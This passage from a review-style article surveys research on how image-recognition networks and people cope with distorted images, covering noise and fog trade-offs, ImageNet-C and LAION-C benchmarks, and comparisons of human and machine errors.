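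These figures include views of every kind, and nobody knows how many were distorted or how useful each was. Huber and colleagues cite recordings from cameras worn by toddlers, who see a few objects again and again. This repetition might teach a child which changes leave an object the same, such as the change in lighting when a cup moves from a bright window to a dark corner. Children can also touch what they see and choose where to look, unlike a network trained on a fixed collection of photographs.

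The third experiment suggests that children might have an inductive bias toward shape. It used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 88% for the youngest children, 97% for adults and 8% for VGG-19. Noise spoils fine texture more than it spoils an outline, so a preference for shape could explain some of people's robustness, although this experiment doesn't test this.

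Even three-year-olds can recognise objects from very little visual information. In *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) showed children aged 3 to 5 objects with complete, disturbed or partly deleted outlines for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masks before and after. The later journal article, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, reports success at 100 milliseconds in children as young as three. Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg now works, reported that the only vision models that did better than the children had more visual experience than a human could ever have.

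Young children have more trouble when they must work out which parts of a picture belong together. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* used two-tone images, which reduce a photograph to patches of black and white. Four- and five-year-olds often found parts of the object with clear outlines, but made large errors when the outlines were hidden or broken. When asked to find a hat, many pointed to a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. Young children's robustness to noise and eidolons therefore doesn't extend to every kind of degraded picture.

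As Huber and colleagues concede, none of these experiments separates evolved abilities from those children learned as babies, because a four-year-old has already had years of practice at seeing. Ayzenberg and Behrmann's *Development of visual object recognition*, a review of research on infants, reports that traces of adult abilities appear within the first year and attributes their rapid development to both biology and experience.

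## What happens when networks are trained on distorted images?

If practice explains part of people's robustness, networks might also catch up by training on distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training a version of ResNet-50, a widely used network design, from scratch on photographs from the 16 categories. They used nine kinds of training image: undistorted colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. They left out eidolons because these took too long to generate for a whole training set. They chose the severity of each training image at random from the levels in the later test, so a network trained on a distortion had already seen it at the severity levels used in the test.

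### Specialists and generalists

Nine of the networks were each trained on one kind of image. They beat people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on, but sometimes lost accuracy on others. The worst failures involved the two kinds of noise, which look much alike to people. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance level on uniform noise, and vice versa.

A lack of suitable training examples could explain the losses even if there is no real trade-off. Training a single network on several kinds of image is one way to test this.

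Geirhos and colleagues first trained each network on a mix of two kinds of images. Half had uniform noise, and the other half came from one of the nine kinds. These networks did better than the specialists on the distortions they had trained on, and on a few others. However, they also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone for 200 passes improved as well, so the extra training may explain most of the gain.

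The team then trained two networks on eight of the nine kinds of image, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds. On the noise left out of its training, each scored only 11% to 14%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing and more than 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise.

The generalists were highly accurate on all eight kinds of images. They used the same design and learning method as the specialists, although they trained for longer. If blurred and low-contrast images had conflicting labels, or if the design were too simple to handle both, more varied training images could not have produced one network that was good at both. The specialists' losses on these images therefore seem to come from their training data, not from the problem itself.

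The generalist scored low on the missing noise because what it learned from other images didn't transfer, and there is no sign that accuracy elsewhere required the low score. The specialist's 70% shows that the noisy images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects, and that a network of this design could learn to use it.

In their footnote, Geirhos and colleagues cite only people as evidence that one system can do well on many distortions at once. Their own generalist networks also support this claim for distortions known in advance. The researchers were more interested in unknown distortions, and argued that nobody can train a network on every distortion because the number is unlimited.

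### ImageNet-C, a test with unseen distortions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a standard test for this kind of transfer. They applied 15 distortions to the test photographs of ImageNet:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

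The test applies 15 distortions at five severities each, which makes 75 distorted versions of every photograph. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test distortions, and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly, because the test would then show little about how the network copes with new distortions.

Some distortions are harder than others, so the official score compares a network with AlexNet, an early and fairly inaccurate one:

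corruption error = 100 × (the network's error rates, summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed in the same way)

After ordinary training, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66 on fog, meaning it makes 66 mistakes for every 100 that AlexNet makes. Its corruption error is 89 on frosted-glass blur, and its mean corruption error, the average over all 15 distortions, is 76.7.

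Part of that improvement over AlexNet comes from ResNet-50's much higher accuracy on clear photographs, not from robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each network's error rises when the images are distorted. By this measure, networks had barely improved between AlexNet and ResNet. Many later papers report plain average accuracy instead. Because both measures average over distortions, we need the results for each distortion to see whether a gain on one came with a loss on another.

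### Why noise training made fog harder

Researchers had noticed that training networks on noisy images made them handle noise and some kinds of blur better, but fog and changes in contrast worse. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) studied this trade-off.

Yin and colleagues explain this by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patches of light and shade, such as a dark dog against a bright wall, and high frequencies are fine details, such as the dog's fur. They subtracted each original image from its distorted version and measured which frequencies the difference contained. Noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph, which consists mostly of low frequencies. Many kinds of blur change mainly the fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly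 affect the broad patches.

Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on broad patches instead. Fog disturbs those patches, which are the information the network uses most.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs after three kinds of training. For noise training, Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise of random strength to every image. AutoAugment is a mixture of image changes that other researchers had tuned to improve accuracy on clear photographs. Yin's team removed its brightness and contrast changes because these also appear in the test.

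| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 distortions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Training on noise raised accuracy by about 25 points on Gaussian noise and lowered it by about 10 on fog and 9 on contrast. To check that frequencies were responsible, the team trained other networks without noise but filtered their input. A filter that favoured high frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. A filter that favoured low frequencies lowered accuracy on fog to 40.3% and raised it on frosted-glass blur to 60.0%. The filters changed only which frequencies were available, so these results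 are good evidence that frequencies were responsible.

Frequencies aren't the whole explanation, though. If they were, training on noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog should help with fog, but when Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but needs the broad patches that make up most of a photograph. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) later compared 48 ImageNet models and found that no single bias it tested, including biases towards certain frequencies, could explain how well models generalise.

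The last column of the table shows that a network can improve on noise without losing accuracy on fog. The AutoAugment network beat the ordinary one on Gaussian noise, fog, contrast and clear photographs. It was still 12 points behind the noise-trained network on Gaussian noise, so we can't tell from these figures whether one network could match the best result on everything.

Yin and colleagues came closer to settling this with an experiment on CIFAR-10. For each of 13 distortions, they trained a network on all the other distortions they could generate and tested it on the one left out.

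| Test distortion | Ordinary training | Noise training | Training on the other distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 90.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 90.2% |

The network in the fog row was slightly better at fog than the ordinary network, even though it had trained on several kinds of noise. Noise in the training data was therefore harmless when combined with other distortions. The trade-off with fog came from training on too few kinds of distortion.

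Each of these networks also did well on a distortion it had not trained on, which the generalists of Geirhos and colleagues had failed to do. But most of the missing distortions closely resembled others in the training data. For example, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle and impulse noise.

*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) applied the frequency explanation by adding wave patterns of many frequencies to the training images. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way was much less sensitive to added waves at all frequencies. AugMix, a popular method that blends several altered copies of each training image, had reduced sensitivity only at some high and middle frequencies.

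### Noise training with better settings

The training method matters as well as the images. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on clear photographs and continued its training with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in every batch. They tried different noise strengths and found that a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 worked best.

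Training on noise raised the network's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some of that gain was unsurprising, since the test includes noise. But accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 other distortions, which the network had not seen in training. Accuracy on clear photographs hardly changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%.

The next table gives rounded accuracies for some of the distortions. The last column is for a network that also trained on "stylised" photographs, which a program had repainted in the styles of various paintings.

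| Test distortion | Ordinary training | Tuned noise | Tuned noise and stylised photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 57% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% | 39% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% | 41% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 58% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 57% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 53% |

The tuned noise helped mostly on distortions that affect fine detail, as Yin and colleagues would expect. But accuracy on fog fell by only 2 points instead of 10, and accuracy on contrast didn't fall at all. Most of the earlier loss therefore seems to come from how the networks were trained. The two studies differ in several ways, including the noise strength and the share of clear images, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Rusak and colleagues did find that training from scratch gave worse results than starting with a trained network.

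With stylised photographs added to the training data, a single network beat the ordinary one by 28 points on Gaussian noise, 11 on fog and 14 on contrast. It gained less than the noise-trained network on defocus and zoom blur, but it was never more than about a point worse than the ordinary network on any of the 15 distortions. Gains on both noise and fog would be hard to explain if robustness to one really conflicted with robustness to the other.

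Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations can lower its accuracy on other distortions. Rusak and colleagues also tested a larger network, ResNet-152, that other researchers had trained this way. It classified 4.6% of foggy images correctly, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152, and 9.3% of images with altered contrast, compared with 42.8%.

To explain why noise training carried over here but not for Geirhos and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues point out that the noise in the earlier study was far stronger. The earlier images also had only 30% of their original contrast, which makes any noise more damaging. Uniform noise with a width of 0.35 has a standard deviation of about 0.2, but at 30% contrast that is equivalent to about 0.67 in a full-contrast image. At the greatest width, 0.9, the equivalent is about 1.7, ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white. The Gaussian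 noise in ImageNet-C has standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.38. Rusak and colleagues therefore showed that noise training can transfer to milder distortions, but not that it would have worked for the earlier networks at the severities they faced.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a network's internal response to a clear image with its response to a distorted version of it. During ordinary training, the two responses in the first layers, which pick out edges and textures, were most alike early on and then drifted apart, so these layers gained some robustness and then lost it.

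To prevent this, Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. When they instead let training continue and later reset those layers to an earlier state, accuracy reached 43.1%. Neither method added distorted training images or changed the network's design, so the gain of up to 3.9 points must come from the training procedure.

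### Gains follow similarity

A training set can exclude the 15 distortions of ImageNet-C and still contain images that resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give motion blur as an example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Some training methods shift an image sideways and overlay the shifted copies, producing an image that looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on these images did better on motion-blurred images. Training on colour changes did not have this benefit.

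To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network that had trained without any of these changes. That layer turns each image into a list of numbers. For an image change t, such as a blur or a shift, they defined

f(t) = the average over images x of [the numbers for t(x) − the numbers for x]

Two changes are similar if they move these numbers in the same direction and by the same amount. The distance between a training method and a test distortion is then

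distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖ over all sampled training changes a

where f(c) is averaged over many random versions of the test distortion. Taking the smallest value means that a single close match is enough, however different the other training images are.

The team combined nine basic image changes in every possible way, which gave 512 training methods, and tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 test distortions, not including brightness, the rank correlation between a training method's distance from the distortion and its error was above 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that the closer method always had the lower error.

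If gains depend on similarity, they should be smaller on distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new distortions, including sparkles, chequerboards and ripples of light, and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network's error rate was about the same on the new distortions (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table shows by how many percentage points each training method reduced the error rate on each test.

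| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new distortions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

In adversarial noise training, which Rusak and colleagues developed from their noise training, a second network learns to produce the most confusing noise it can. Less than half of the method's benefit carried over to the new test. The networks in the last two rows had somewhat different training settings from the rest, so their reductions are less exact. DeepAugment, which alters images by disturbing the internal workings of another network, did best in combination with AugMix, but its gains were very uneven. It reduced error by 31 points on one kind of wave-like noise and by about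 2 points on dark sparkles.

Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different design. These networks' error didn't consistently rise on the new distortions, so the distortions weren't simply harder. On average, methods that use a wide range of image changes kept more of their gains than Patch Gaussian, which uses only one.

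These findings support a more modest reading of Rusak and colleagues' result. Training with tuned noise gained 11 points on frosted-glass blur, but that distortion works partly by swapping nearby pixels at random, and Mintun and colleagues found that it behaved more like noise than like blur. A distortion can therefore be similar to those in the training set even when it has a different name.

Similarity between distortions can't explain everything either. Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise look alike to people, yet the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one didn't generalize to the other. Generalization presumably depends on how similar the distortions are for the network, which needn't match how similar they look to people. The extreme severity of the distortions may also have contributed to the failure.

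Mintun and colleagues also measured how much adding unrelated distortions to the training data increases error. In one experiment, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. In another, adding many image changes unlike the test distortion raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. If networks need only a few examples of each distortion, training on a wide mixture can cover many distortions with little loss of accuracy on any of them.

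Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which further training on several kinds of blur slightly reduced performance, and other work in which networks trained on noise could not fit their training images well. These look like limits of particular networks and methods, since a photograph keeps its label whichever kind of blur is applied.

### Do the trade-offs persist in larger models?

Most of these experiments used ResNet-50 or smaller networks for CIFAR-10. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with a vision transformer in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026). A vision transformer is a more recent design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They took a model already trained on millions of photographs and trained separate copies further on 10,000 blurred or 10,000 noisy images.

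Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but made little or no difference on noisy or clear images. Training on noise likewise raised accuracy on noisy images and left it almost the same on blurred and clear ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that training for robustness to one kind of distortion neither improved nor reduced robustness to the other.

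This experiment resembles the specialist experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, but it found no losses. This is probably because the model could already recognise clear photographs and the further training was gentle, whereas the earlier specialists were trained from scratch. But with only 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The team also tried only two distortions, which did not include fog or contrast, where noise training had lowered accuracy most.

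Some researchers still train a separate model for each distortion. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) do this with copies of a vision transformer. Each copy learns to give a distorted image the same internal description that the original model gives the clear one. The distortions are severe, and one leaves only 10% of the pixels. They explain that this training lets a copy specialise "rather than averaging across distortions". However, someone has to know in advance which distortion an image has.

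The severity of the training distortions can also create a trade-off within a single type of distortion. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares ways of training networks to cope with snow and rain. Networks trained at moderate severity did better on mild distortions and had better-calibrated confidence, while those trained at the highest severity did better on extreme distortions. The paper leaves to future work whether its trade-offs between robustness, calibration and computation persist with larger models and data sets.

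Size alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, compared many popular vision models and found that those with more than 100 million parameters gained very little robustness for the extra computation. But in *DINOv2* (2023), which trained models of four sizes on the same image collection, the ImageNet-C error score fell steadily from 54.4 for the smallest to 28.2 for the largest. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), had the best ImageNet-C result among the models compared. Larger models may help when the training data and method suit them.

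*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that models that handle both images and text are also robust to many common distortions, presumably because their training data already contain them. Their robustness is uneven, however. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), mild frosted-glass blur reduced accuracy on one set of questions by 8.1 points, more than most other distortions did at high severity. At higher severities, the most harmful changes included elastic stretching and a form of resampling. Such weak spots are evidence of a trade-off only if fixing one makes the model worse at something else. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, improving accuracy on blur did not reduce accuracy on noise.

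## Do machines now match people across distortions?

In 2018, people were more robust than well-known networks on nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tested. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models and found that the best ones beat people on most of the tests, though not on blur.

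### Seventeen sets of images

The team assembled 85,120 answers from 90 participants on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets used the distortions of the 2018 study. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. As before, each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. In 2018 each participant saw different images, but this time several people saw each image, so the team could compare people and models image by image.

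The table shows average accuracy over the 17 sets. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues left out the mildest version of each graded distortion and every severity at which people's average accuracy was below 20%.

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| People | | between 70.8% and 73.3% |
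| CLIP, which learned from captioned images | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 with extra data | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but differ by almost 12 points. Across all 52 models, accuracy rose clearly with training set size, but using a transformer made no significant difference on its own.

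The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including noise, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon, where people had been far ahead in 2018. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and blur. Of the twelve original distortions, people kept their lead only on blur.

The choice of severities may have helped people slightly, because it removed images that people can't recognise but a machine sometimes can, such as those at 1% contrast. People might do better with longer to look, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues accept, so the short viewing time probably hurt them more than the choice of severities helped.

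Not every method of making networks robust helped. Five versions of ResNet-50 had different amounts of adversarial training, from none to a great deal. A small amount left average accuracy almost unchanged, at about 55%, but the largest lowered it to 50.1%. Rotating an image by 90 degrees reduced these networks' accuracy by about half.

### Had the models already seen the distortions?

People upload many blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures, so a training set of hundreds of millions of web images will include such distortions. The accuracy of a model trained on those images may come from training on pictures similar to those in ImageNet-C, so a good score on that benchmark doesn't necessarily show that the model can handle a distortion absent from its training data.

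Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They thought CLIP's training data probably included few of their exact distortions, such as eidolons, but more greyscale and low-contrast images than the training data of ordinary networks.

*LAION-C* looked for direct evidence in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. A search for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms easily found similar pictures for all four groups of distortions. The paper also cites earlier work which found that LAION-400M overlaps with popular tests of unusual image styles.

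A search like this shows that such images exist, but not how many there are or how much a model learns from them. But the impulse-noise experiment by Mintun and colleagues suggests that a few may be enough.

The objection applies only to claims about unseen distortions, and not to the claim that one model can handle many distortions at once.

### Six artificial distortions

*LAION-C* is an attempt to test web-trained models on distortions they haven't met. Its designers made six that they thought would hardly ever occur online:

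- Mosaic replaces each small tile of a photograph with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random rectangles sideways, misaligns the colours and draws horizontal lines across the picture.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
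- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The designers applied each distortion at five severities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, which gives 131,040 test images. They set the strongest level to reduce either people or a medium-sized vision transformer to guessing.

Nineteen students each labelled 600 of these images, giving 11,400 answers in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category, much more time than the participants in 2021 had. They practised on clear images and on distortions that weren't in the main test. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each distortion.

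The researchers tested 58 vision models and two multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept text and images. They report accuracy on each distortion for the multimodal models and 16 of the vision models. The second column of the table shows the highest score among those 16, and the third shows the score of one of them, the vision transformer EVA02-L.

| Distortion | Highest vision model | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average person | Best person |
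|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
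| All six | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

The best person beat every listed model on Mosaic and, by half a point, on Glitched. People also beat all the models at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. The models did far better on the other three distortions, which cover the object or change its brightness.

The last column is a demanding standard because it takes the highest scorer separately for each distortion. The 55.2% at the bottom is the average of those six top scores, and no single person achieved it. Each top score comes from only about 300 answers, so its sampling error is nearly three percentage points, and picking the highest of about six people biases it slightly upward. The best person's 4.4-point lead on Mosaic could therefore be partly luck.

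For robustness to many distortions at once, the results for individual models matter more than the highest score in each row. EVA02-L was the only listed model to beat the average person on all six distortions, and it beat the best person on four. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 81.2% of clear ImageNet photographs correctly but averaged 19.9% across the distortions.

### Training on the six distortions

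Some of the scores might have been low only because the distortions had removed the objects. To check this, the researchers took ViT-H, a very large vision transformer already trained on two billion captioned web images, and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
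| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Clear photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The network improved on all six distortions and lost only 0.6 points on clear photographs, so there was again no sign of a trade-off between distortions. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images still contained most of the information a network needs. Strong mosaics seem to destroy more of it, since accuracy on them reached only 47.7%.

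*LAION-C* also breaks these results down by severity, and that breakdown gives quite different starting accuracies for Geometric Shapes and Stickers, so the size of those two gains is less certain. The experiment doesn't test transfer to new distortions, because the network was trained and tested on the same ones.

### How unfamiliar are they?

The designers give two further reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is that LAION-C is harder. The better models all score near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, but their scores on LAION-C vary widely. However, even a familiar distortion can be hard if it hides the object. The stickers in LAION-C cover about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest.

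The other reason is a measurement called FID, which uses a network to turn each image into a list of numbers and then compares the average and spread of those numbers in two collections. LAION-C was at a distance of about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was at about 40. This is better evidence, but FID compares whole collections, so a few thousand similar pictures among two billion would barely change the average. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, and LAION-C's Glitched distortion is based on a public program for making glitch art.

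Some training methods also resemble the test. The EVA and BEiT models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which is similar to recognising an object under stickers. All four listed models trained this way scored at least 34.6% on Stickers, while none of the other 12 vision models scored above 24.6%. This training can't explain every result, since the two BEiT models scored below 12% on Geometric Shapes, which also hide parts of the object.

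Exposure to web images doesn't seem to explain the LAION-C results by itself. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on LAION's two billion images averaged 36.4%, while another trained on ImageNet-21k, a curated collection of about 14 million images, averaged 47.1%, the same as the average person. The two models were almost equally accurate on clear photographs, though other differences between them may matter, such as how finely they divide an image.

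The two tests also rank models in a similar order. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both. Success on ImageNet-C therefore predicts success on stranger distortions to some extent, though a generally better model would tend to score higher on both anyway.

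A model can also answer correctly when little of the object is visible. The researchers think that when stickers cover much of a photograph, some models rely on the background that remains. A patch of water suggests a boat, for example, which counts as a correct answer, but relying on water would fail for a boat on a trailer. The vision models also had more exposure to typical backgrounds than the students did, because the test photographs came from ImageNet and the models had been trained on other ImageNet photographs.

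### Models that handle both images and text

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the average person overall but not on Mosaic or Glitched. Their errors on images with stickers typically came from something shown on the stickers. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current multimodal models can do.

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) is a more recent test that includes GPT-5.4, but it measures a different ability. Models saw a distorted image and picked, from four answers, which distortion it had and how strong it was. The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of the images, and their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time.

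These scores measure how well a program identifies distortions, which is a different ability from robustness. Someone can recognise a dog in a blurred photograph without knowing whether the blur came from the lens or from movement, and a program can identify blur without recognising the dog. Strong distortions usually make objects harder to recognise, but they are easier to identify, so GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38.4% on the mildest distortions to 72.9% on the strongest.

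### Testing every level of severity

Results also depend on which distortion severities a test includes. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, argue that tests with a few fixed severity levels have made machines look closer to people than they are. They tested 21 models and 7,718 online participants on 14 distortions. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories.

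To put all distortions on one scale, they used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of an image's visible information survives:

visual change = 1 − VIF, or 0 if this is negative

Visual change is measured on a scale from 0, where the image is intact, to 1, where all the visible information is destroyed. The five severities of ImageNet-C cover only about 56% of this range for Gaussian blur and 33% for motion blur, and they include almost nothing below 0.5 for Gaussian noise.

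Shen and colleagues instead sampled severities at random, drew a curve of accuracy against visual change, and averaged accuracy over the whole range. They then compared each model with people:

human-relative score = 1 − (average human lead) / (average human accuracy)

The human lead counts as zero wherever the model is ahead. If people average 80% and their lead over a model averages 20 points, the model's score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every severity.

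No model matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. On Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people only when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where human accuracy was falling fast. One of the three was the largest DINOv2 model, which ranked first on ImageNet-C at the time.

This conflicts less with the 2021 results than it seems to. Six of the 14 distortions are kinds of blur, and people were ahead on blur in 2021 too. The list doesn't include rotation or eidolons, on which models had overtaken people. Most of the 21 models were trained only on ImageNet, and the 21 didn't include Noisy Student or the EVA models. The study shows that people keep an advantage over many robust models at moderate severities, especially on blur, but not that the strongest models have the same weakness.

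The researchers tested people online, so they had little control over screens, lighting or attention. This probably lowered people's accuracy, although tests to exclude careless participants would have offset some of the effect. The true human advantage over these models may therefore be larger than measured.

Further training on distorted images can narrow the gap between machines and people. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 53.2% accurate on images with median blur, averaged over all severities, compared with about 84% for people. After further training on about 12,000 distorted images, it reached 69.4%. Its accuracy on frost and frosted-glass blur rose by similar amounts.

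Shen and colleagues also found that four kinds of noise, including Gaussian and uniform, affected people similarly. Most models, however, performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

### Do machines and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. As Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, predicting which images people get wrong is a much stricter requirement than matching their accuracy. The usual measure is error consistency:

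error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers count as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of images by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

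In the 2021 study, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.281. Noisy Student was the most accurate model by far, but its error consistency was 0.169, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.208. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets where people did better than the models, including blur, but not on the other 12. The models seem to have surpassed people on those 12 by using different information.

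The models' errors often matched each other's more closely than they matched people's, apparently because the models had learned from the same photographs. On edge drawings, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on stylised images.

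On *LAION-C*, error consistency between people and models was at most about 0.45. But only one person labelled each image, so there is no figure for how well people agree with each other on these distortions.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made that comparison for the 2021 images. They grouped the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy and excluded those that reduced people to guessing, because agreement between guesses means little. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. None of the 31 models came close to the human level.

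Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but less human-like ones on very difficult images. CLIP and BLIP, which learned from images and text together, were the most consistently human-like. People were often more accurate than the models on strongly blurred images.

Low agreement between machines and people suggests that they rely on different features of an image, so a distortion that leaves people's accuracy high could still remove the features a machine uses. Low agreement doesn't itself make a model less robust, because robustness depends on how many images the model gets right, regardless of which ones they are.

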